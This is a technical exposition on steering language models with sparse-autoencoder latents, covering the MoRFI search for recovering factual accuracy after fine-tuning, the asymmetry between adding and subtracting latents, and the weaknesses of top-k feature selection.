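To avoid a full sweep, Dimakopoulos and colleagues use a quick screen followed by a finer search. They steer the version of each model that trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone. For one list of latents and one sign, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Steer along each latent at a coefficient of 0.4 and measure accuracy on the development questions.
2. Discard every latent that fails to beat the unsteered model, and keep the 40 most accurate of the rest.
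3. Try each of these at 15 coefficients, from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and record the one that gives the highest accuracy.
4. Rank the latents by that highest accuracy and report the first ten.

With two signs and two shortlists, this gives four ranked lists per model.

The clearest example is latent 21682 in Llama, the decreasing latent behind the rise from 17.8% to 23.8% described earlier. Subtracting it at the screening coefficient of 0.4 improves accuracy by 27.6% in relative terms, to about 22.8%, so it easily qualifies for the finer search. In that search, accuracy peaks at a coefficient of 0.70, which gives the full relative gain of 33.4%.

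The known-facts model's 33.3% is 15.5 points above the unsteered score, and steering closes about 39% of that gap:

$$\frac{23.8 - 17.8}{33.3 - 17.8} = \frac{6.0}{15.5} \approx 0.39$$

No other latent on the same list has nearly as large a gain. The second, 10405, has a relative gain of 11.6%, the third 3.8% and the tenth 1.2%, which is only about 23 more correct answers. Latents in the top ten can therefore differ widely in effect, so the tuned gains are much more informative than the ranks.

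### The cost of the search

For Llama's 160 increasing latents and one sign, the screen takes 160 evaluations and the finer search takes up to 40 × 15 = 600, for a total of up to 760. Each evaluation uses 10,461 development questions, so the total is up to about 8 million answers. Reusing the screen's results at 0.4, which is one of the 15 coefficients, would save 40 evaluations.

Without the screen, the same list would need 160 × 15 = 2,400 evaluations per sign. The screen avoids more evaluations as the list gets longer. For Gemma's 713 increasing latents, the two-stage search takes at most 1,313 evaluations instead of 10,695.

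These totals are upper limits because fewer than 40 latents may pass the screen. When Dimakopoulos and colleagues applied the algorithm to Llama latents that fell steadily with longer training, and subtracted each one, their "top ten" contained only four latents.

If every curve had one peak, an experimenter could find the best of the 15 coefficients in at most six evaluations, by repeatedly discarding the part of the range that cannot contain it. That would reduce the 600 evaluations to at most 240. But chance differences between neighbouring coefficients, or the less regular curves described above, could cause the search to discard the part that contains the best coefficient.

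*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares other ways to save effort. One is to try strengths in ascending or descending order and stop at the first success. This suits finding a strength that works on a particular prompt, but not ranking features by peak accuracy, because the first improvement may not be the largest. Another is to reuse the strength that worked best for the same concept on training data. *MoRFI* similarly reuses a coefficient from the development questions on the test questions.

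The most thorough method in that comparison tries every steering strength on each prompt and keeps the best one, which sets an upper limit on success. On factual questions, this method would need the answer key to determine which strength had worked, so its score would overstate what steering could achieve in practice.

### Latents that the search can miss or misplace

Screening at a single coefficient favours latents that work near that coefficient. Latent 10405, the second-best on the list, reaches its peak accuracy at 0.15 and passed the screening at 0.4 only because it still beat the unsteered model there. If its accuracy had fallen slightly faster, the algorithm would have discarded it without trying it at 0.15.

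The published rankings don't show how often this happened, because they include only latents that passed the screen. In Llama's four lists, 6 of the 40 latents peak at a coefficient of 0.20 or below. None do in Gemma or Mistral, where the lowest best coefficients are 0.35 for Gemma and 0.25 for Mistral. Latents that work at low strength may be rare in those two models, or the screen may have removed them. A second screen at 0.15 would help show which. For Llama's 160 increasing latents, it would add 160 evaluations to the 760, plus the tuning of any latents that passed only the second screen.

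The screen can also misjudge latents that need a strong push. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report the gains at 0.4 for the leading latents, which makes it possible to compare the order before and after tuning. These are the four from Mistral:

| Latent | Sign | Relative gain at 0.4 | Best coefficient | Relative gain at best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61325 | Subtracted | 35.4% | 0.55 | 39.2% |
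| 18848 | Added | 26.7% | 0.55 | 31.2% |
| 41844 | Added | 16.0% | 0.75 | 24.9% |
| 7859 | Subtracted | 13.0% | 0.75 | 39.8% |

Tuning the coefficient moves latent 7859 from last to first. It passed the screen comfortably, but a latent with the same effect after tuning and a weaker one at the fixed coefficient could rank outside the top 40 and be excluded. Tuning makes less difference in the other two models. In Llama, the four leading latents gained an average of 18.6% at the fixed coefficient of 0.4 and 20.7% after tuning.

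The best coefficient for latent 7859 is also the highest one tested, so its accuracy may still have been rising when the search ended. The same is true of 11 of the 120 latents in the ranked lists, five in Gemma and six in Mistral. For these, the reported gain is only the best within the tested range. Testing higher coefficients could increase 7859's lead over 61325 or leave the order unchanged.

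Another limitation is that the ranking uses only the height of a latent's peak, not its width. For example, a latent that raises accuracy by 10% at a coefficient of 0.30 but lowers it at 0.25 and 0.35 would rank above one that raises it by 9% everywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. Few people would choose the first latent, because its peak might be an accident of the development questions, and a small change in the average vector length, such as one caused by a new prompt format, could turn its gain into a loss.

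The smooth curves for the leading latents in *MoRFI* are reassuring on this point. Llama's latent 27191 gained about 7% at both 0.4 and its best coefficient, 0.50, so its peak is fairly flat. The lower-ranked latents are more doubtful because their gains are small. Publishing the full curves for all 40 finalists would require no new measurements, since the search has already made them.

An experimenter who cares about reliability could rank latents by their average gain over a range of coefficients, or by the width of the range in which they beat the unsteered model. Khan and colleagues rank latents by the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed effect, with lower coefficients ranking higher. These rankings would differ from the one in *MoRFI*, though latent 21682 would probably keep its place in a ranking by average gain, since it does well at both 0.4 and 0.70.

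### Pushing further than fine-tuning did

If steering worked by undoing the effect of fine-tuning, the best push might be about as large as the shift that fine-tuning caused. Dimakopoulos and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between the average middle-layer activations of the known-facts and unknown-facts models. For all twelve leading latents, the best push was longer than this distance, by a factor of 1.9 to 4.1. The table gives the distance both as a raw length and as the coefficient that would produce a push of that length:

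| Model | Distance between the two models | Equivalent coefficient | Best coefficients of the four leading latents | Best push relative to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.03 | 0.18 | 0.35–0.70 | 1.9–3.9 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.29 | 0.20 | 0.45–0.75 | 2.3–3.8 times |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.49 | 0.19 | 0.55–0.75 | 3.0–4.1 times |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues attribute this to their unit for coefficients, the average vector length on Alpaca. The vectors for their factual questions may be on a different scale, so a given coefficient could be a larger push than it seems. This doesn't explain much, because the search could have selected smaller coefficients, and a different unit would have changed their values but not which push worked best. In Llama, they tried pushes as short as 0.56, about a quarter of the distance between the two models, and longer ones gave higher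 accuracy.

The screen is more likely to have contributed. In all three models, a coefficient of 0.4 is at least twice the distance between the known-facts and unknown-facts models. A latent that restored accuracy at the right push size but did harm at twice that size would not have reached the finer search. The twelve leading latents all come from the group that tolerates larger pushes.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues also suggest why such large pushes do so little damage. The later layers may correct for an imprecise intervention, so that many different middle-layer states lead to similar outputs. They may tolerate pushes in some directions better than in others, which would explain why the best coefficient varies so much between latents. The researchers leave direct measurement to future work. One could test the explanation by following the steered activations through the later layers to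 see whether they move back towards those of the known-facts model.

Comparing lengths also leaves out direction. Only part of the shift from fine-tuning lies along any one latent's direction, so the excess measured along that latent alone is even larger than the factors in the table. Latent 21682 is a decreasing latent, so subtracting it pushes the model further from the known-facts model along that direction.

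## Adding a feature compared with subtracting it

Fine-tuning on unknown facts makes some latents fire more and others fire less. Latent 21682, the best in Llama, fires less as the share of unknown facts grows, yet subtracting it improves accuracy. This is an exception to the obvious way of undoing the damage, which is to subtract the latents that fire more and add the ones that fire less.

The rule does hold for the shift as a whole. Dimakopoulos and colleagues measured how much each latent's average activation differs between the known-facts and unknown-facts models, and combined the differences into one vector:

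$$\delta = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_i^{\,unknown} - \bar{z}_i^{\,known}\right) d_i$$

Subtracting *δ* from the stream of the unknown-facts model raised accuracy in all three models, and adding it lowered accuracy. But steering with most of the leading single latents raised accuracy more than subtracting *δ* did. The researchers infer that a few components of *δ* carry the useful signal, while the others weaken or reverse it. Latent 21682 is probably one of those that reverse it, since subtracting *δ* adds a little of 21682 back.

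### Four combinations of trend and sign

Steering against the trend means subtracting an increasing latent or adding a decreasing one. Steering with the trend means doing the opposite. These are the best relative gains in each of the four ranked lists in *MoRFI*:

| Model | Increasing, added | Increasing, subtracted | Decreasing, added | Decreasing, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 20.6% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
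| Gemma 2 9B | 9.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 24.9% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 39.8% |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that subtraction mostly gives larger gains than addition. They compare 21.7% from addition with 33.4% from subtraction in Llama, 24.9% with 39.8% in Mistral, and 9.0% with 18.5% in Gemma. These pairs come from different columns of the table. The Llama pair uses only decreasing latents, the Gemma pair uses only increasing ones, and the Mistral pair compares an increasing latent with a decreasing one.

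For a consistent comparison, the best addition and the best subtraction can each come from either list. Subtraction then leads by 33.4% to 21.7% in Llama and by 39.8% to 31.2% in Mistral. In Gemma, addition leads by 19.0% to 18.5%, a difference of about 11 questions out of 10,461, which is effectively a tie. The claim therefore holds in two of the three models.

Each of those figures depends on a single latent, though. Averaging the ten latents in each list gives a different picture:

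| Model | Increasing, added | Increasing, subtracted | Decreasing, added | Decreasing, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 5.0% | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 11.9% | 29.0% | 22.3% | 19.7% |

Steering against the trend has a larger effect than steering with it in all six comparisons, two per model. Subtraction has no general advantage over addition. Averaged over both lists, addition has a much larger effect in Llama, subtraction has a much larger effect in Mistral, and the two are almost equal in Gemma.

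Merging each model's four lists and keeping its ten largest gains gives 30 entries in total. Of these, 26 steer against the trend, but only 16 are subtractions. Steering against the trend is therefore a much better rule for choosing the useful sign than always subtracting. But two of the four exceptions, lat 21682 in Llama and 7859 in Mistral, are the best latents in their models.

The evidence is weakest for Llama's increasing latents, where subtraction has the higher average because of one latent, 20649, with a gain of 20.6%. Without the top latent in each list, the averages are 3.5% for addition and 3.3% for subtraction.

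Steering with the trend could help for at least two reasons. A decreasing latent might interfere with recall, and fine-tuning might have weakened it, but not enough. Or a strong push in that direction might help for reasons unrelated to what the latent does when it fires. The gains alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Trends across training lengths

Dimakopoulos and colleagues also steered the latents from their second search, for trends across training lengths, in the same damaged model. The average gains of the top ten were:

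| Model | Increasing, added | Increasing, subtracted | Decreasing, added | Decreasing, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.9% (four latents) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.0% | 10.6% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16.3% | 19.0% | 22.7% | 23.4% |

Steering against the trend does better in four of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. It does worse for the decreasing latents in Gemma and, narrowly, in Mistral.

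Part of the reason is that a latent can rise along one axis and fall along the other. Fifteen latents appear in the published lists for both axes, and nine of them have opposite trends. For example, Gemma's latent 5105 fires less as the share of unknown facts grows but more as training gets longer. Adding it gives the same 19.0% gain on both lists because the intervention is the same, but this counts as steering against the trend for unknown facts and with the trend for training length.

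The researchers see the overlap between the lists as a sign that both searches pick up a shared signal. They give four Llama latents as examples, all of which have opposite trends on the two axes. The searches find some of the same useful directions, but the overlap doesn't support the idea that the trend determines the right sign.

Reversed labels can explain the result in Mistral. Two of the latents that work best when subtracted, 61325 and 42562, rise with the share of unknown facts and fall with training length. Without the latents known to reverse, adding Mistral's decreasing latents averages 22.4% and subtracting them averages 20.6%, which restores the pattern.

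The published lists contain no such explanation for Gemma's exception. The exception also remains after removing the strongest latent from each side, with averages of 3.5% for addition and 4.3% for subtraction. Longer training also has unrelated effects, so a trend along this axis may be a poorer guide to the damage.

### Why the two signs are not mirror images

A conventional SAE latent's activation is never negative. Suppose a latent fires at 3 on one token in ten and at 0 on the rest. Adding 5 units of its direction moves the residual stream roughly to where the latent would fire at 8 on the first group and 5 on the second. Subtracting 5 units would correspond to activations of −2 and −5, which the SAE cannot produce. On nine tokens in ten there was nothing to remove, so the subtraction pushes the stream into a region that the latent's usual examples don't cover.

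An activation of zero can also hide very different starting points. Before applying the function *σ*, the encoder computes a pre-activation for each latent:

$$p_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here *w_i* is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and *b_i* its offset. With ReLU, pre-activations of −0.1 and −6 both give an activation of 0. But Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, take a value near zero to mean that the stream is only weakly aligned with the latent, and a strongly negative value to mean that something is suppressing the latent.

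Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, so that "shovel" became "yellow shovel", and looked for latents that stopped firing on the noun. If latents worked like a list of properties, the longer phrase would keep every latent that "shovel" activated and add latents for "yellow". They instead found a substantial mismatch between how much people judge the meaning to change and how much the set of active latents changes.

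Negative steering subtracts the same amount whether a latent's pre-activation at a token is strongly negative or near zero. If it is already strongly negative, subtracting moves the model's state further in a direction it had already taken, but if it is near zero, the result may be a state that rarely occurs. Recording pre-activations during the search would show which case is more common for latents such as 21682, and would add little overhead because the encoder already computes them.

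### Latents with two ends

*AbsTopK* attributes part of the problem to the design of the SAE. If a model represents a contrast such as male and female along one axis, an SAE with non-negative activations needs two latents that point in opposite directions. The paper proposes allowing negative activations so that one latent can represent both ends of the axis.

A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, while an AbsTopK SAE keeps the *k* largest in absolute value. With *k* = 2 and pre-activations of 2.1, −3.0, 0.4 and −0.2, TopK keeps 2.1 and 0.4, but AbsTopK keeps −3.0 and 2.1. In the paper's main example, one latent activates positively on "man" and negatively on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

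The researchers compared the two designs, along with a JumpReLU SAE, by steering Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B to handle harmful requests more safely. They used two layers of each model. Averaged over these four settings, the results were:

| Method | Safety score (HarmBench) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.0 | 64.8 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| TopK SAE | 73.8 | 62.0 |
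| AbsTopK SAE | 75.6 | 63.7 |
| Difference in means | 75.9 | 63.5 |

Steering with AbsTopK makes the model slightly safer than steering with the other SAEs does, and lowers its general knowledge score by about 1 point rather than almost 3. It works about as well as steering with the difference in means, which needs labelled examples. These results are good evidence that AbsTopK latents are more useful for steering. They are only indirect evidence for two-ended latents, because the experiment didn't include steering away from safety to see whether that has the opposite effect.

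Opposed pairs would also affect how to read the four lists in *MoRFI*. Suppose that latent I points towards one end of an axis and latent J towards the other, and that fine-tuning moves the model from J's end to I's. Latent I is then an increasing latent and latent J a decreasing one, but subtracting I steers the model in the same direction as adding J. The same finding would therefore appear twice in the ranking. The cosine between the two decoder directions is enough to detect such a pair, because it is close to −1.

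A reversed direction can also have its own meaning. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe in words an SAE direction added to the residual stream. Reversing individual directions changed the descriptions in corresponding ways. These models learned to produce a description for any direction they receive, so the result is better evidence that reversed directions are readable than that ordinary models use them.

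### Odd and even parts

Even if both directions were equally meaningful, opposite pushes would usually have unequal effects, because the later layers are nonlinear. Let *E*(*x*) be the change in accuracy from a push *x*, which is positive for addition and negative for subtraction. For moderate pushes,

$$E(x) \approx a x + b x^2$$

The first term changes sign with the push and the second does not. Writing *E*₊ for the effect of adding a given amount and *E*₋ for the effect of subtracting the same amount, an experimenter can separate the two without knowing the shape of the curve:

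$$\text{odd part} = \frac{E_+ - E_-}{2}, \qquad \text{even part} = \frac{E_+ + E_-}{2}$$

The odd part measures how much the choice of sign matters, and the even part is the effect that both signs share. Their sum is *E*₊, and the even part minus the odd part is *E*₋. Both signs help when the even part is larger than the absolute value of the odd part.

As an invented example, take a latent with *E*(*x*) = 4*x* + 8*x*², in percentage points of accuracy:

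| Coefficient | Added | Subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | +4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | +7.5 | +1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

At a coefficient of 0.25, adding this latent helps and subtracting it does harm, but at 0.75 both help. The odd part of the effect, which reverses when the sign of the coefficient does, grows in proportion to the coefficient. The even part, which is the same for both signs, grows with the coefficient's square, so it matters more as steering gets stronger. A test at a low coefficient could therefore suggest that subtracting this latent does harm when a test at a higher one would have shown a gain.

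What a ranking can explain depends on whether adding and subtracting a latent have opposite effects. If adding a latent for place names helps and subtracting it hurts, the model plausibly had too little of whatever the latent represents. If both help, this explanation fails, because the model can't have had both too little and too much. The gain may instead come from disrupting an unwanted behaviour that the model learned in fine-tuning, and many other directions might do that equally well.

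One source of an even effect is simple geometry. If *d* is at right angles to the stream vector *h*, then adding or subtracting it gives a vector of the same length:

$$\lVert h \pm \alpha d \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \alpha^2}$$

Suppose the residual stream vector has length 8 and the steering vector has length 4 and is at right angles to it. Adding or subtracting the steering vector then gives a vector of length 8.9. When the next layer rescales this vector to its standard size, everything that was already in the stream shrinks by about 11%, whatever the steering vector represents.

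Steering along random directions can measure such shared effects. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the odd parts cancel on average, and the mean effect of many random pushes estimates the even part that doesn't depend on a particular latent. Subtracting that estimate from a latent's own even part shows whether any effect specific to that latent remains.

### Both signs on the same latents

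The published lists don't allow this calculation for the leading latents, because they report each latent only with the sign that worked. However, if a latent is missing from the top ten for one sign, its gain with that sign at the screening coefficient of 0.4 cannot exceed the gain of the tenth-place latent, because otherwise it would have passed the screen and ranked above that latent.

Subtracting Llama's latent 21682 at 0.4 gives a gain of 27.6%. The latent is not among Llama's ten best additions, the last of which gains 10.2%, so adding it at 0.4 gains at most 10.2%. The odd part, which is half the difference between the two gains, is therefore at least 8.7% in size. The same reasoning gives at least 9.2% for Llama's latent 20649 and 13.6% for Mistral's 61325. The choice of sign matters for these latents, though their even parts could also be large.

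No latent among the 120 entries for the unknown-facts axis made the top ten in both directions. This is evidence against large positive even parts, which would put the same latents on both lists. It is only weak evidence on whether latents that help in one direction do harm in the other, because unrelated rankings of this size would share only one or two latents by chance.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues did steer one set of latents both ways at a fixed coefficient. These were latents with large differences in means that the trend tests had rejected, 40 for each trend in each model. Because the odd and even parts are simple sums, the averages over each group of 40 are enough to calculate the group's average parts. All figures are relative gains in per cent:

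| Group | Added | Subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, higher after fine-tuning | −10.3 | −7.3 | −1.50 | −8.80 |
| Llama, lower | −10.3 | −7.0 | −1.65 | −8.65 |
| Gemma, higher | −2.1 | −1.7 | −0.20 | −1.90 |
| Gemma, lower | −1.9 | −2.5 | +0.30 | −2.20 |
| Mistral, higher | −10.2 | +0.1 | −5.15 | −5.05 |
| Mistral, lower | −4.8 | −2.7 | −1.05 | −3.75 |

The average even part is negative in every group. Steering of this size typically reduces a model's accuracy by between 2% and 9% whether the latent is added or subtracted, so a latent can produce a gain only if it has a substantial odd part or an unusual even part. The average odd parts are mostly small, but this could be because positive and negative odd parts cancel out in the average.

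Subtraction does better than addition in five of the six groups, including two in which fine-tuning had lowered the latents. This gives some support to the researchers' claim about subtraction, using latents that were not selected for their steering effect. One possible reason is that adding a latent promotes the words most associated with it on every token, while subtracting it spreads the change over many alternatives. The advantage is small, however, with subtraction improving accuracy for 58 of the 240 latents and addition for 50. Outside Mistral's first group, addition improved accuracy for more latents than subtraction did.

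### Steering grids

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a single steering test can give a misleading account of a latent. They instead steer with a single latent, several latents together and a random direction, each at positive and negative coefficients of several sizes. Their tables include both signs at matching strengths, so readers can calculate the odd and even parts for individual latents.

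The four cases below use the share of replies that contain a disclaimer about being an AI or, for the first latent, philosophical vocabulary. The changes are in percentage points:

| Latent and coefficient | Unsteered rate | Added | Subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human art and expression, 500 | 50.0% | +48.6 | −40.3 | +44.4 | +4.2 |
| Gemma, AI disclaimers, 200 | 97.2% | 0.0 | −36.1 | +18.1 | −18.1 |
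| Qwen, AI disclaimers, 500 | 87.5% | −53.1 | −14.6 | −19.3 | −33.9 |
| Qwen, AI disclaimers, 1000 | 87.5% | −87.5 | −84.4 | −1.6 | −85.9 |

Adding the first latent has nearly the opposite effect to subtracting it. Gemma's latent has an effect in only one direction, so the part of the effect that reverses with the sign and the part that doesn't are equal in size. Qwen's disclaimer latent reduces disclaimers whether it is added or subtracted, and by a coefficient of 1000 the effect is almost the same for both signs. An experimenter who tried only subtraction at that strength would conclude that the latent causes disclaimers, while one who tried only addition would conclude that it prevents them.

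These results partly reflect the limits of the scale. A rate of 97.2% can hardly rise, so adding Gemma's latent might well promote disclaimers without any visible effect. At the other end, almost any steering that wrecks the text will reduce the rate to zero. The accuracies in *MoRFI* start between 15.7% and 19.1%, which leaves more room for improvement than for harm.

The grids also separate the effect of sign from the size of the disturbance. Adding 1000 units of Qwen's main philosophical latent lengthened the stream vectors by a factor of 1.58, and subtracting 1000 units lengthened them by a factor of 1.57. Both turned the vectors by nearly the same angle. But disturbances of the same size can damage the text by very different amounts. Replies kept 94% of their normal variety of vocabulary when the researchers subtracted 500 units of Qwen's disclaimer latent, but only 46% when they added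 500.

Gemma has a clearer example, with a control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three latents together on ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. They compared the results with those for five random directions, using pushes of the same total length:

| Direction | Broken replies when added | Broken replies when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents together | 21 of 36 (58.3%) | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
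| Random directions | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |

The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the gap in the second row shows roughly how much the two columns can differ by chance. The gap in the first row is far larger. Adding the three latents filled the soup recipe with phrases such as "human-made human-created", while subtracting them did almost no damage at this strength.

The most distinctive damage in Qwen, the meaningless codes described earlier, appeared when the researchers subtracted three related latents together. To test whether any three latents would do this, they subtracted five other sets of three, using steering vectors of almost the same length. They chose latents that were active on ordinary tasks but unrelated to philosophical vocabulary. None of the 360 replies contained the codes, compared with 7 of 72 for the original three. However, the other sets damaged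 the text in different ways. Depending on the set, between 8.3% and 54.2% of replies broke down into loops or fragments.

### Choosing which signs to test

Testing both signs doubles the number of evaluations in a search, from up to 1,621 to up to 3,242 for Llama's two shortlists. Predicting the useful sign beforehand would avoid this doubling if the prediction were accurate.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to use how common a behaviour was before steering to predict whether adding or subtracting latents would do more damage. In Gemma, where disclaimers were already near their maximum, adding several latents together did more damage than subtracting them. Llama's unsteered behaviour was also fairly close to its maximum, so the researchers expected the same result and recorded that prediction before testing it. Instead, both directions caused damage. Replies kept 42% of their normal variety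 of vocabulary with addition and 30% with subtraction, compared with at least 90% under random pushes of the same length. By the researchers' count, the rule has been right for one model out of three, and they recommend testing both signs.

The trend is a better predictor in *MoRFI*, but steering only against it would still have lowered the best gain in Llama from 33.4% to 21.7%. It would have made almost no difference in Mistral and none in Gemma. Testing only subtraction would have found the best latent in Llama and Mistral and come within 0.6 percentage points of the best relative gain in Gemma, but it would have missed 14 of the 30 largest gains.

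A compromise that needs fewer evaluations is to screen every latent with both signs and run the finer search only on the best 40 results overall. For Llama, the screen would take 842 evaluations and the search 600, or 1,442 in total, and this would produce one ranking instead of four. Because the screen would be more selective, it would remove more of the latents that work best at low coefficients, such as 10405.

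The choice of model to steer matters too. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* added latents to the original GPT-4o to see whether it would start to misbehave, and subtracted them from misaligned fine-tuned versions to see whether their behaviour would improve. This gives each test room to show an effect, since the original model has little misbehaviour to remove. But because the two results start from different models, they can't be used to split the effect of steering into odd and even parts.

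The same design could be applied to factual recall by adding increasing latents to the known-facts model, or subtracting decreasing ones, and checking whether its accuracy falls towards that of the unknown-facts model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered only models that had trained on unknown facts, so they tested whether steering could restore accuracy. The reverse test would need random directions for comparison, because almost any strong steering lowers accuracy. It would be most informative for latents such as 21682, where the trend and the useful sign disagree. If that latent interferes with recall, adding it to the known-facts model should reduce accuracy more than adding a random vector of the same length.

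## Why taking the top k features goes wrong

Many steering methods don't measure the effect of each latent individually. They give every latent an activation score and steer with the *k* highest-scoring latents together. This saves a lot of computing, but it works well only if a high score means a large effect, *k* is about right, and latents that are useful individually are still useful in combination. Each of these assumptions can fail, for different reasons.

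### High scores and small effects

Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared their shortlists with a ranking by the difference in means between the known-facts and unknown-facts models. For each shortlist, they took the same number of latents from the top of the other ranking and counted those that appeared on both:

| Model | Trend | Latents on each list | On both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
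| Llama 3.1 8B | Increasing | 160 | 28 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decreasing | 261 | 65 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Increasing | 713 | 293 | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Decreasing | 463 | 172 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Increasing | 642 | 199 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Decreasing | 611 | 198 | 32% |

The researchers tested whether the difference in means had picked out useful latents that *MoRFI* missed. They steered the 240 highest-scoring rejected latents described earlier, with both signs at a coefficient of 0.4. Accuracy rose in only 17 of Llama's 160 tests (11%), 39 of Gemma's (24%) and 52 of Mistral's (33%). The average gains in those successful tests were 4.4%, 1.3% and 4.0%. At the same coefficient, steering the four leading *MoRFI* latents in each model raised accuracy by an average of 18.6%, 11.7% and 22.7%.

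These results make the difference in means look worse than it is. Each latent counts twice, once per sign, so a latent that helps in only one direction adds a failure as well as a success. If we count latents instead of tests, 41% to 65% of Mistral's rejected latents and 13% to 21% of Llama's helped with at least one sign. The leading *MoRFI* latents were also selected by a steering search over hundreds of candidates, so they should beat latents not selected for their effect. A fairer comparison would use the share of all shortlisted latents that raise accuracy at 0.4. The first stage of the search measures this share, but the published results leave it out.

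The tests also found useful latents that *MoRFI* had rejected. Subtracting Llama's latent 32644 gave a 17.2% gain without any tuning, which would have put it second on its list, far ahead of the third-place latent at 8.4%. Latent 13122 would have come third on another list. Latent 6284 gave a 7.3% gain, about the same as the best latent on a third list. In Gemma and Mistral, no rejected latent would have reached a top ten without tuning.

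Ranking by difference in means would still have missed five of the twelve leading latents, including three of Gemma's four. Its lists do include the other seven, while the overlaps in the table would predict only about four. Twelve latents are too few to be sure, but the score seems to carry some information about steering effects, just not enough to identify the best latents.

Other scores have similar problems. *Key Path Identification* used mutual information to shortlist latents for steering models to follow a document that contradicts their memory. Steered one at a time in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, most of the shortlisted latents corrected relatively few answers, and a handful corrected many more. In one of the layers, weak latents ranked above the most useful one. Guo and colleagues examined the latents with the largest coefficients in a fit to activation data and found that the coefficients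 were typically 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect. Between 21% and 50% of these coefficients had the wrong sign.

In two examples from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025), the latents' labels were no better a guide to steering success than their scores. Xie looked for latents that were among the most active at the end of a prompt only when the prompt included a given instruction. For an instruction to write in JSON, Xie found three latents, all with labels that mentioned JSON. Steering with each one separately, without the instruction, produced valid output in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases. For an instruction to use only lower-case letters, Xie found two latents whose labels had no obvious connection to lower case, yet steering with them succeeded in 91.1% and 92.2% of cases.

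### Choosing *k*

Liu and colleagues tested how the number of latents affects steering in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. They used three tasks: following a document that contradicts the model's memory, writing positive film reviews, and continuing a text without toxic language. For each of the four scores described earlier, they raised *k* from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100. Success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. In a separate test of the toxicity task on Gemma, using ten times as many latents lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the score.

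The *k* with the highest score can also make the model write nonsense. In Llama 2, steering by difference in means had unusually high success on the toxicity task, but only because the model no longer wrote anything meaningful. The task measures the share of replies that aren't toxic, so meaningless replies count as successes. Liu and colleagues therefore kept *k* at 100 for this combination in their main comparison.

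Too small a *k* can also hurt results. *Key Path Identification* starts from a fixed number of high-scoring latents in each layer, then narrows them down. In Llama 3 8B, starting with 5 per layer corrected 114 answers, starting with 10 corrected 141, and starting with 30 corrected 132. The choice mattered less in Gemma 2 9B, where the same starting numbers corrected 148, 150 and 135. The right number evidently depends on the model and on how the latents are processed afterwards, so a value of *k* from one paper is a poor default for another.

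Liu and colleagues also tested whether the top 100 latents were a good set of 100. They kept the top 50 and filled the other 50 places at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating this 32 times for each score. Some of these sets beat the original top 100, so the rankings are unreliable in that range, and a latent ranked 140th may be more useful than one ranked 60th. However, this result doesn't show how to find better sets. Some of the 32 draws would probably beat the top 100 by luck even if all the candidates were equally useful, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to fill the 50 places.

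### Feature splitting and its neighbours

One reason useful latents can score badly is feature splitting, in which an SAE uses several latents for what a person would call one concept. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller when a large SAE represents a token with one specialised latent instead of two general ones. The SAE may then have separate latents for insults, complaints and sarcasm instead of a single latent for anger.

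Suppose one such latent fires at strength 5 on 40% of toxic texts, another fires at strength 5 on 4% of them, and neither fires on polite texts. Their differences in means are 2.0 and 0.2, so the first scores ten times as high. But if the cosine between their decoder directions is 0.9, pushing along one mostly pushes along the other, and steering with either could have nearly the same effect. The score depends on how often each variety of the concept occurs in the data, which doesn't change the effect of steering along its direction.

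Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this by training linear probes, simple classifiers that find the direction separating positive from negative examples. Latents with high scores tended to point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Most lower-ranked latents did not, but a few did. This is only indirect evidence that those few are useful for steering, because steering with the probe direction itself helped little in Gemma 2 2B, raising success from 41.1% to 42.4% on contradictory documents and from 62.5% to 63.5% on toxicity.

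Their remedy, neighbour integrated feature selection, changes which *k* latents the experimenter uses:

1. Take the 2*k* latents with the highest scores as a pool.
2. Work down the pool from the top. Add each latent to a core set, together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, measured by the cosine between decoder directions.
3. Stop when the core latents and neighbours add up to *k*.
4. Multiply each neighbour's steering coefficient by its highest cosine with any core latent, so that distant neighbours count for less.

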